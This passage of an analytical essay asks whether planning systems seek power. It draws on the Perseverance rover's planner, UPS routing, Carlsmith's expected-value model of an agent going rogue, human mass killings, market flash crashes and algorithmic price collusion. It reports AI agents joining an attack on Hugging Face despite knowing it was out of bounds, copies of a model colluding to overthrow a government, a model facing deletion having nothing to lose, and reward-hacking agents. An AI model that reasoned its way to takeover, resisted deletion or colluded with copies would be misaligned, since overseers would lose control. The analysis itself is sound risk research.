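The Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner on Mars since October 2023. Before then, engineers on Earth scheduled its activities in advance, with generous margins because they could not predict the rover's temperature or battery level exactly. The planner revises the schedule as conditions change. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by September 25, 2025, it had executed 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, with 10,688 rounds of scheduling. There were very few anomalies, and none made the team go back to the old method.

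Perseverance's planner also schedules the rover's sleep, because the rover uses energy faster than it gains it while awake and needs to save power for later work. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA, calls this scheduling "shutdowns and wakeups". The planner revises its schedule only while the rover is awake, so it is planning interruptions to its own operation.

Omohundro's chess robot avoids being unplugged because it could then win no more games. A rover's nap, by contrast, makes more activities possible. The same reasoning can therefore lead a planner to choose shutdown or avoid it, depending on how shutdown affects its objective. We can't infer from the rover how a planner would treat a permanent shutdown, because the rover's planner schedules a wakeup after each nap.

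The planner also uses the energy it saves for activities that engineers have marked as optional, to be done only if there are resources to spare. Chien describes an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days in which the rover completed 96% of these optional activities, adding about 7.7% to its directly assigned activities. This is an instrumental use of resources by a deployed planner, and it is what the engineers wanted.

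Different software steers the rover. In *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that the rover had driven more than 42 kilometers by December 2025. They describe over 90% of that distance as autonomous, although their breakdown shows that about 75% was driven in the mode in which the rover finds its own way around obstacles. Even in that mode, people on Earth can mark areas the rover must not enter.

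### Costs missing from the objective

Solvers can still do harm when their formulas leave out something that matters. UPS's first version of ORION searched for low-cost routes that reached customers on time, but drivers couldn't use the results. It scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting parcels from them. It also changed the order of stops from day to day regardless of how workers had loaded the van, so drivers spent longer searching for packages. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or give it up. Bad map data contributed to the failure, but much of the trouble came from leaving out requirements that drivers understood.

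Some of the missing costs concerned safety. The lowest-cost route along a busy street may zigzag between customers on opposite sides, which makes an accident more likely, so the team raised the cost of routes with zigzags or left turns. The solver will still include a left turn if avoiding it would add more cost than the penalty, so the size of the penalty determines how much extra driving the company will accept to avoid the risk.

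Navigation apps cause a similar problem when they send commuters through residential side streets. Each driver wants the fastest route, but that objective leaves out the effect on everyone else. In a simple model adapted from an example by the economist Arthur Pigou, a highway always takes 60 minutes, and a shortcut through side streets takes 60s minutes when a share s of the drivers use it. The shortcut is faster as long as anyone is still on the highway. An app that finds each driver's fastest route therefore keeps sending people to the shortcut until everyone uses it and the trip takes 60 minutes, the same as the highway.

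The average trip takes 60s² + 60(1 − s) minutes. This is lowest, at 45 minutes, when s is one half, with half the drivers taking 30 minutes and half taking 60. Each driver's calculation leaves out the delay that one more car causes the others.

Even the 45-minute solution leaves out the harm to people who live on the side streets. If the noise and danger from each car there are as bad as the loss of 30 minutes of a driver's time, the best share of cars to send down those streets falls from a half to a quarter. An app that minimized total driving time would then send twice as many cars past their houses as it should. It would do this even if it planned well and did not seek power.

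Carlsmith expects harm without power-seeking to be easier to limit, and UPS's experience with ORION supports this. When ORION produced bad routes, UPS stopped using them and changed the formula, and the program did not resist. But UPS had a strong reason to fix ORION, because bad routes cost it money. The residents of a side street can't change a navigation app's objective, and the company that can may lose little by leaving it alone. A harmful optimizer may therefore stay in use for a long time, even if it does nothing to resist changes, because the people it harms have little influence over the people who run it.

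### What decades of narrow solvers can prove

UPS has used operations research, the field these methods come from, since the 1950s. None of the programs described here has tried to gain power over anyone, but this does not show that planners in general are safe or that broader ones will be.

A standard rule of thumb seems to support this. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/n, which is about 0.03% for the 10,688 rounds of scheduling on Perseverance. But the rule assumes that future trials will be like past ones, and for some kinds of power-seeking the past runs hardly count as trials. A solver with no action for acquiring drivers will acquire none however many times it runs, so we can't learn from those runs what it would do if it had such an action.

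Someone who thinks planners are safe however broad their models and actions become would expect parcel routing and crew scheduling to have a clean record. So would someone who thinks planners become dangerous once their models and actions are both broad enough. The record therefore gives us almost no reason to favor either view, but it is strong evidence against the view that planning is dangerous by itself. It also rules out a simple version of the closed-world explanation, on which a planner is safe only if its model contains nothing real, because ORION's model contains real streets and customers. ORION's list of possible actions, however, is short and was written by people.

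The same system's earlier record can also be misleading when the settings are more similar. The fault that stopped Remote Agent had not occurred in thousands of earlier opportunities on the ground. The software that tracks Perseverance's motion by comparing camera images has succeeded 99.83% of the time, but Maimone and colleagues found that 34 of its failures, 42% of the mission's total up to December 2025, occurred on one 75-meter stretch of almost featureless ground.

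The record of narrow solvers would be a better guide to the future if most planners stayed narrow. Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect that many will. Specialized systems often do a job well, many tasks don't seem to need strategic awareness, and the risks of broader planners may put developers off building them. But he also thinks developers will face strong pressure to build them, because planning with a broad understanding of the world is useful for many tasks people want to automate.

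In December 2025, NASA used Anthropic's Claude models to plan two drives, of 210 and 246 meters, for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude used images and terrain data to produce a path and a list of waypoints, a job that human planners normally do. Engineers then ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Claude is a broad model, trained on far more than Martian terrain, but in this task it could only propose a path for people to check. Two successful drives under these conditions are evidence that a broad model can do a narrow job safely when its output is also narrow, but they are little evidence about broad models with more freedom to act. Those models have a much shorter record, which already includes the attack on Hugging Face.

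## Humans as planners who rarely cause catastrophe

Chess engines and route planners are harmless largely because they model little of the world or have few actions to choose from. People have neither limitation, so those limitations can't explain why few people ever attempt a large seizure of power. An ordinary adult makes plans all day, understands what money or political office would make possible, and can lie, steal or recruit allies to get them. People also have strategic awareness almost by definition, since Carlsmith uses human understanding as the standard for it.

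Humans plan and are strategically aware, but they rarely cause catastrophes. This counts against the simple claim that planning and strategic awareness together are enough to make an agent dangerous. It doesn't refute Carlsmith's full argument, because that argument is about systems that outperform the best humans.

### When a seizure of power pays

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith says an agent "goes rogue" when it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Besides the right kind of agency and motivation, this requires that going rogue be rational for the agent overall. He simplifies the decision to a choice between the agent's best rogue option and its best non-rogue option. The rogue option may succeed or fail. Success brings a pay-out, which is the power the agent ends up with, but the agent also has to follow a path to get there. The decision then depends on the chance of success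 and on four attitudes:

- Ambition is how much the agent values the pay-out.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it must do along the path.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- Satisfaction is how much it likes its best non-rogue option.

Carlsmith describes an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she does, she will have to leave her old life and live abroad under another name, which makes the money less attractive. She will also have to lie and steal. If she fails, she might just not get into the system, or the police might catch her. If she doesn't try, she keeps her job.

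Suppose success is worth 100 to her, after subtracting whatever she dislikes about the steps it takes. Failure is worth −20 and her ordinary life is worth 10. If p is her chance of success, the theft has an expected value of 100p − 20(1 − p), which is greater than 10 only if p is above 25%. In general, if success is worth S, failure F and the ordinary alternative B, and S is the largest of the three, the attempt has a higher expected value than the alternative only when p is greater than (B − F)/(S − F).

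| Change to the example | Success | Failure | Ordinary life | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −20 | 10 | 25% |
| She likes her job more | 100 | −20 | 40 | 50% |
| Failure means a long prison sentence | 100 | −200 | 10 | 70% |
| She hates stealing | 40 | −20 | 10 | 50% |
| She must share the money with three others | 25 | −20 | 10 | 67% |
| Failure leaves her no worse off | 100 | 10 | 10 | Any chance at all |

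In the original example, she steals at even odds. At those odds, she would stay honest if her scruples lowered the value of success by more than 60. If they lowered it by more than 90, she would value success less than her job and would not steal at any odds.

She is an equally good planner in every row, and the money would always be useful to her, so whether she steals depends on the other factors. Carlsmith also notes that an agent may never consider a rogue option, either because it would have rejected the idea anyway or because it overlooked a plan it would have liked. Many employees have presumably never wondered how to hack the payment system.

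### The price of taking over the universe

Attempts to seize very large amounts of power usually have so little chance of success that other factors hardly matter. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the example of someone who wants some good romance. Taking over the universe would help, but it isn't worth considering because it would be extremely hard and take vast resources. She thinks the same is true of almost any human goal.

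Suppose someone has a one in a billion chance of taking over the world, and failure is still worth −20 and an ordinary life 10. By the formula, the attempt is worthwhile only if success is worth more than about 30 billion, which is 3 billion times as much as an ordinary life, and few people value anything that much.

Grace accepts that taking over would probably be easier for an advanced AI system than for her. But she argues that the difference would have to be large enough to turn a laughable idea into the best available option. She regards the size of that difference as an empirical question that the usual arguments don't answer.

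Carlsmith explains why those arguments could leave the question unanswered. In much of the classic literature, a superintelligent system could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Its chance of success is close to 1, so it can ignore the consequences of failure, and it can probably find a path that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. It would then take over if it even slightly preferred a world it controls to its best alternative. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system told to make one paperclip takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded.

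The paperclip example depends heavily on takeover carrying almost no risk. Suppose the system is 99.9% sure that it has made its paperclip, a successful takeover would raise that to 100%, and a failed one would lead people to destroy the paperclip. The system should then attempt a takeover only if it is more than 99.9% sure of succeeding. A system with such a modest goal would have to be extraordinarily powerful before attempting a takeover made sense.

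*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a similar conclusion more formally. Near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless they already expect to do very well without it or the costs of seeking it are very high. But in a world like ours, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power is also risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may therefore be of little use in predicting what agents in such a world will do.

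The downsides of violent takeover do less to rule out gradual and lawful routes to power. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a commenter who had argued that violent takeover has large downsides and risks conceded that this argument did not address a peaceful takeover, in which people voluntarily hand control to AI systems over time. People also take lawful routes to what they want, since most who want more money look for a better job and very few rob a bank.

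### How rarely is rarely?

How often human planners have caused catastrophes depends on whether we count people, rulers or species. In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino estimates that mass killings took 60 million to 150 million lives in the twentieth century. He defines a mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. At $10 million of damage per life, roughly the value US agencies use, 100,000 deaths reach the $1 trillion threshold for a catastrophe.

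Very few people plan such catastrophes. Roughly 10 billion people were alive at some point in the twentieth century. Even if 10,000 of them had a leading part in planning mass killings, that would be one person in a million. Many more people carried out the killings, but Valentino argues that small groups of political or military leaders usually made the plans.

Rulers have a much worse record. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) looked at 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them, or 28%. These were governments in crisis, so the rate for all governments would be lower. But they are a useful comparison for an AI system with great power and a reason to use it, because their leaders could kill on a large scale and often believed they would gain from it.

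According to Valentino, leaders usually turn to mass killing to achieve another goal, such as defeating a rebellion or remaking society, after other methods have failed or seem likely to fail. This is the kind of instrumental reasoning that writers on AI risk fear, and it leads to catastrophe far more often among rulers than among people in general. The difference may arise because power removes the restraints that keep other people in check, or because ambitious and ruthless people are more likely to gain power. If the loss of restraints is the main reason, we should worry about giving any planner a lot of power. If the main reason is who gains power, an AI system's motives matter more, and so does how developers choose which systems to deploy.

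Humans are only one species, and they have done enormous harm to others. Sandom and colleagues (2014) found that 177 species of large mammals disappeared between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, in a pattern that fits the spread of humans better than changes in climate. Researchers still disagree about how much humans contributed to these extinctions. Cooke and colleagues (2023) estimate that people have driven about 1,430 bird species extinct, around one in nine.

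Hardly any of these extinctions were planned. Hunters planned hunts and settlers planned farms, and rats from their ships ate the eggs of ground-nesting birds. Planners therefore caused the harm, but mostly without planning to gain power over the animals that died out. Carlsmith expects this kind of harm to be easier to limit, but the birds had no way to make people change what they were doing.

Within our own species, too, whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on whose losses we consider. About nine in ten of the people living in the Americas died in the century or so after Europeans arrived, mostly from epidemics that nobody planned. This ended many of their societies, though humanity as a whole survived.

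Humans have never caused an existential catastrophe for humanity, but we could hardly have observed anything else, because nobody would be here to record a plan that had wiped us out. Leaders have also had large nuclear arsenals only since the 1950s. Before then, probably no one could have ended civilization on purpose, so most of history is little evidence of what people would do with that ability.

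Hardly any individual has ever caused a catastrophe, but it isn't rare for rulers in a crisis to cause one, or for humans as a species to cause one for weaker species. AI systems with little power might resemble the average person in this respect, while very powerful systems might be more like the rulers or the species.

### What holds people back

One explanation of human restraint is that people have similar abilities. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by secret scheming or by joining with others. So nobody can expect to dominate everyone else alone. This explanation would be a poor reason to trust a system far more capable than any person.

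Grace doubts that people's similar abilities do much to explain why they rarely cause catastrophe. People differ a great deal at some mental tasks. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 Elo points, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But cleverer people don't generally end up ruling the others. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force.

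These comparisons are all within the human range, so they don't show what effect a much larger gap would have. The amount of intelligence matters as well as its level. Grace points out that AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Making many copies of the weaker systems could bring their combined capability closer to that of the stronger ones.

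People also depend on one another. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His power comes from other people's knowledge and work, and from ways of coordinating with them. Even with von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years. Someone who wants to take over a country likewise needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or warn others.

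An AI system may depend on society too. Grace thinks humans would probably own such systems and keep the money the systems earn, and might deny them legal rights and positions of authority. But a system that can be copied needs fewer human helpers, because its copies could do much of the work. A would-be dictator who had these copies would no longer need to persuade a hundred thousand people.

Copies of an AI model are also likely to have the same motives. Suppose a company employs a million people, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to help overthrow the government. About 1,000 employees will be willing, and about 999,000 others might report them. Now suppose the company replaces them all with copies of one AI model, which has the same one in a thousand chance of being willing. The average number of willing workers is still 1,000, but the actual number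 will usually be zero and occasionally a million, with no honest colleagues left to report them.

Real copies would not be as uniform as this. Carlsmith points out that copies of a model might each want power for themselves, and overseers could restrict how they communicate. Copies also face different circumstances, as OpenAI's agents did in July, most of which never joined the message board. Models from another company, trained by different methods, might be more independent. But Carlsmith thinks preventing a superintelligent system from taking over would require a lot of work by other very capable AI systems. If those systems sided with the one they were supposed to be watching, or went rogue separately, people would be in serious trouble.

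Law deters people from crime by making it less likely to succeed and by making failure worse for them. It works less well on rulers, who may control the police and the courts. It also depends on the criminal having something to lose. Suppose a company plans to delete a copy of an AI system tomorrow, and will do nothing worse to it if it goes rogue and fails. If the copy cares about its own survival, it is like the employee in the last row of the table, for whom any chance of success is good enough. Fines and prison sentences have no obvious equivalent for software, though the law could still punish the people who deploy it.

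Copies can also make many attempts. If a method works 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. But a developer who catches one copy can withdraw all of them, which works only if people notice a failed attempt before another succeeds. Courts don't punish a criminal's identical twin, so people could respond more harshly to a rogue AI than to a human criminal. Carlsmith is very wary of using punishment to keep AI systems safe. He suggests that people could also try to make the non-rogue option better by the system's own standards, just as an employer might give the employee a job she enjoys more.

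The last explanation is moral inhibition. Most people wouldn't rob a neighbor even if they were sure of getting away with it, and Thorstad adds that most find the idea of world domination rather unappealing. This restraint doesn't depend on weakness, so it could hold for a system far more capable than we are. Copying would also help, because if developers gave one system good motives, all its copies would have them too.

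The inhibition is hard to make reliable. Carlsmith describes a worry that a very capable system with a firm rule against lying or killing would find some way to take over that its own concept of lying or killing didn't cover. He thinks this might be manageable in practice if developers could really control a system's inhibitions, because they could also rule out manipulation, hacking and takeover itself. A person's rule against murder has a similar weakness, because the person can decide that a particular killing doesn't count. Many of the people who have taken part in mass killings presumably thought murder was wrong but had come to believe that those killings were justified or necessary.

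### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's bank-robbery example relies on moral inhibition. Anyone who argues that AI poses an existential risk therefore has to explain why a similar inhibition wouldn't stop AI systems from permanently disempowering people. Thorstad examines two attempts to explain this and thinks neither succeeds.

The first attempt appeals to misalignment, meaning that a system has goals its developers didn't want. In one real example, a simulated agent that was supposed to water tomatoes was rewarded for seeing fewer dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when it had plenty and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't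 threaten humanity.

He expects more capable systems to understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway.

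The second attempt is mathematical and uses Turner and colleagues' result about randomly chosen reward functions. A system that has been shut down has no options left, so by their reasoning an agent does better by avoiding shutdown under most reward functions. In a simple version, an agent will settle permanently in one of five states, one of which is being shut down. If each state is equally likely to be its favorite, the agent will avoid shutdown 80% of the time.

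Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states and there are still four others, the same reasoning implies that 96% of agents will choose Dreamland. Developers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems too easy. If agents would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states was never a good way to predict what they would do.

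A defender could reasonably reply that developers want useful systems and would train them not to abandon their tasks to count sheep, but this reply relies on a claim about training, not on the theorem. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also challenges the model that Benson-Tilsen and Soares use to argue for convergence.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the convergence claim but proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. If it would be happy with nine of the outcomes, it should rule out the bad one, which guarantees a good result, while the other choice gives it only an 11 in 12 chance.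 If it would be happy with only one, it should make that one more likely, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. So we need to know something about an agent's goals before we can say which choice gives it more power in a sense that predicts behavior. Someone content with an ordinary life, for example, may want only enough power to avoid disaster.

Thorstad's last objection is similar to Bales and colleagues' objection about randomly generated goals. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so if we shuffled his values among the possible outcomes, most of the results would favor a crime. But his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made his decent values likely. He thinks good training could make decent values likely in an AI system too, even if the training were far from perfect.

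Whether it will is an open question, and the human comparison only partly supports him. The leaders in Harff's study also grew up among other people and presumably learned that murder was wrong, yet mass killing occurred in more than a quarter of the crises she examined.

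## Trading algorithms, pricing algorithms and automatic triggers

The criterion looks too broad because most of the planners described so far do little harm. It may also be too narrow. Many trading and pricing programs follow a simple rule, such as selling a certain amount every minute, and some have done a lot of damage when one program's sales set off another's.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

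On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained almost all of them over the next quarter of an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, traces this "flash crash" to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned.

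The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly it sold them. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but trading is also heavy when a few firms sell the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, did this that afternoon.

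| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling. |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders and other buyers absorb the sales. The high-frequency traders build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce this holding. The price drops about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their combined holding. The price drops another 1.7%. |
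| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange automatically halts trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop. |

The fund company's rule called for selling another 900 contracts for every 10,000 that the high-frequency traders bought and sold among themselves. On one day in the previous year, the company had sold at least as many contracts as it did on May 6, but it had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that day, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

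The halt applied only to futures, and some individual shares kept falling after it. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level, and there were few buyers left. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later canceled these trades.

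### The dispute over the cause

Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade, and concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. These traders often buy or sell the last few contracts available at the current price just before the price moves, leaving slower traders with a worse one. On a calm day this only speeds up small price changes, but during a steep fall it removes buy orders when they are already scarce. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. On this account, their programs made the crash worse by trading as usual in a market that could no longer absorb it.

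The CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders and canceling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. In 2016 he admitted this and pleaded guilty in a related criminal case. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept several very large sell orders a few steps above the best price and modified them over 81,000 times on the day of the crash, so that almost none went through. These orders made up 20 to 29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini.

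Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They favor the regulators' original explanation, a very large sale in an already unsettled market. The timing also weakens the case against Sarao, because his program canceled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. His admissions are good evidence of what he did, but they were part of a settlement and can't establish what his orders caused. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some trading programs may have been monitoring the market for orders like his.

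Neither Sarao nor the fund company was planning a crash. Even if Sarao's orders mattered, he was trying to profit from small price swings. A crash like this one doesn't require any of the programs to predict anything. Some high-frequency programs may have predicted the next price and picked a trade accordingly, which a defender of the criterion could call planning in a small way, but outside analysts can't check this because they have no access to the programs' specifications.

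### How a small fall becomes a large one

Suppose something lowers a price by d percent, and a fall of any size sets off automatic sales that lower the price by a further g times as much. The first round of sales adds a fall of gd, those sales set off others that add g²d, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

d + gd + g²d + … = d/(1 − g).

A 1% shock becomes a 2% fall when g is 0.5, a 10% fall when g is 0.9 and a 20% fall when g is 0.95, so a small increase in g has a large effect when g is already high. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. In a real market the fall would still end, because the sellers would run out of assets to sell or the low price would attract buyers.

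The feedback g is the amount of selling that a given fall sets off, multiplied by how far each unit of selling moves the price. Suppose a 1% fall sets off $100 million of sales, which lower the price by another 0.5%. Then g is 0.5. If so many buyers leave that the same sales lower the price by 0.9%, g rises to 0.9 and the total fall is five times as large. Every program is still following the same rule, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

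Buyers did leave on May 6. According to testimony from CME Group, which runs the exchange, sales of about 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points, or roughly 1.2%, in the last half second before the halt. Those contracts were about 1.5% of the number the fund company wanted to sell.

### The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges run a system much like the one in the formula. Their most popular product is the perpetual future, a contract that lets people bet on a currency's price with a deposit much smaller than the bet. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives an example in which a price fall of about 10% would wipe out a trader's deposit. To avoid being left with the loss, the exchange automatically liquidates, or sells, such positions when the deposit runs low. These sales can lower the price and trigger more liquidations. The liquidation rules on Hyperliquid,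 a large exchange, are public and leave nothing to discretion (*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, 2026).

On October 10, 2025, the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), citing a consulting firm, reports that exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, a one-day record. That figure is the total size of the bets, and the traders' own losses were smaller.

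The one direct measurement of the cascade suggests that it was not runaway feedback, although it looks like a clear example. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) estimates both of the quantities that are multiplied to give g, which was possible because Hyperliquid publishes every trade. Their product never went above about 0.2, and at that level feedback adds only a quarter to the original shock. A second estimate compares the $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour with the $733 million in the whole episode. The total is 1.14 times the initial amount, which implies a g of 0.12.

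The second estimate is open to doubt because it treats everything in the first half hour as the shock, and that is enough time for many rounds of automatic selling. If only the first $100 million came from outside, the same total would imply a g of 0.86. The first estimate doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one exchange. Forced sales on Hyperliquid could lower prices on other exchanges and set off sales there, which could then lower prices on Hyperliquid further. Garcia Seuma doesn't rule this out.

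Other automatic rules helped keep g down. The exchange's reserve fund took almost 63% of the forced sales, so those never reached the open market. In the worst minute it took $576 million of $641 million. Hyperliquid also closed about $2.05 billion of positions that day by auto-deleveraging, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). When losing traders' deposits can't cover what they owe, this procedure typically closes the positions of winning traders. So a fixed rule can also stop a cascade, though here some people lost profitable positions.

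### Knight Capital and the missing counter

One faulty program can do a lot of damage without any feedback from other programs. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a piece of code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the old code again.

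According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers in July 2012 but missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders to the exchanges and, without its counter, kept sending them. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

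Knight's staff could have caught the error before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails about it, but they generally didn't read messages of that kind. They later tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for shutting the router down.

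Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and merged with a competitor the following year. It also paid the SEC (2013) a $12 million penalty. Its orders moved 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors got worse prices, or sometimes better ones.

By the end the router had built up positions worth about $6.65 billion, as a system that seeks resources might. But it had no goal that those positions would serve, and it didn't predict what would happen if it kept trading. Someone who saw only its orders could easily have mistaken it for a very unskilled investor trying to build large positions.

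### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

People wrote the rules that caused harm in these cases, but pricing programs can also learn harmful behavior that nobody wrote. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the basic version of the experiment, two simulated firms sell competing products. Every round, each firm's program sees the prices from the last round and picks one of 15 prices.

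The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and price. There are 225 possible situations (15 times 15) and so 3,375 entries. Each entry, Q, estimates how much profit the program will make from now on if it charges that price in that situation. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation).

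Here α controls how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much the next round counts compared with this one. Suppose the old entry is 40, the program earns a profit of 3, and the best entry in the new situation is 42. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the new entry is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (3 + 39.9), or 40.29. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks a price at random, less often over time.

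Nothing in the table describes customers or the other firm, and the programs can't communicate. Yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, and typically gained 70 to 90% of the extra profit the two firms could have made by acting as a monopoly. To find out how the programs kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one to undercut the other for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The price war made undercutting unprofitable. The result held when costs, demand and the number of firms changed, though the effect was smaller with more firms.

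It isn't clear whether these programs are planners. They choose prices by estimated long-run profit, and an observer could predict them fairly well by assuming they plan to punish undercutting. That counts as evidence of planning under Carlsmith's definition, but the definition also requires something close to a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and the table only records how well each price has worked. In this respect the programs resemble DeepMind's chess network, which rates moves without searching. Q-learning programs would also adapt less well to a new competitor than a planner with a model, because they would have to learn what to charge by trial and error, while the planner could work it out.

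### How far the pricing result extends

One objection is that the programs often need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. With one price change a minute, half a million rounds would take nearly a year, and most shops would lose a lot of money from the random prices the programs try while learning. Companies could train the programs in a simulation first, but a simulated market may not be much like the real one.

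Prices can also be high for reasons other than punishment. If both programs happen to try high prices early on and stop experimenting too soon, they may never discover that undercutting is more profitable. Customers are still overcharged, but high prices of this kind may be easier to prevent. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also estimate what they would have earned at other prices. When the programs were designed to maximize only immediate profit, the first kind could end up close to the monopoly price, while the second kind reached the competitive price. Better knowledge of the market therefore helped customers in this case, whereas we would expect it to make things worse if planning with a model were the source of the harm.

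Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in a real market, German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In towns with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted it. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, and they don't know what kind of algorithm it was, so the result doesn't show that any station used Q-learning.

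More capable systems can do the same thing faster. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. These models may well plan, so planning seems to be one of several ways this harm can arise.

### Automatic retaliation

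The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a much more dangerous automatic rule in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine" that could destroy all human life, controlled by a computer connected to sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions, the computer would set off the machine. In theory, this would deter anyone from attacking.

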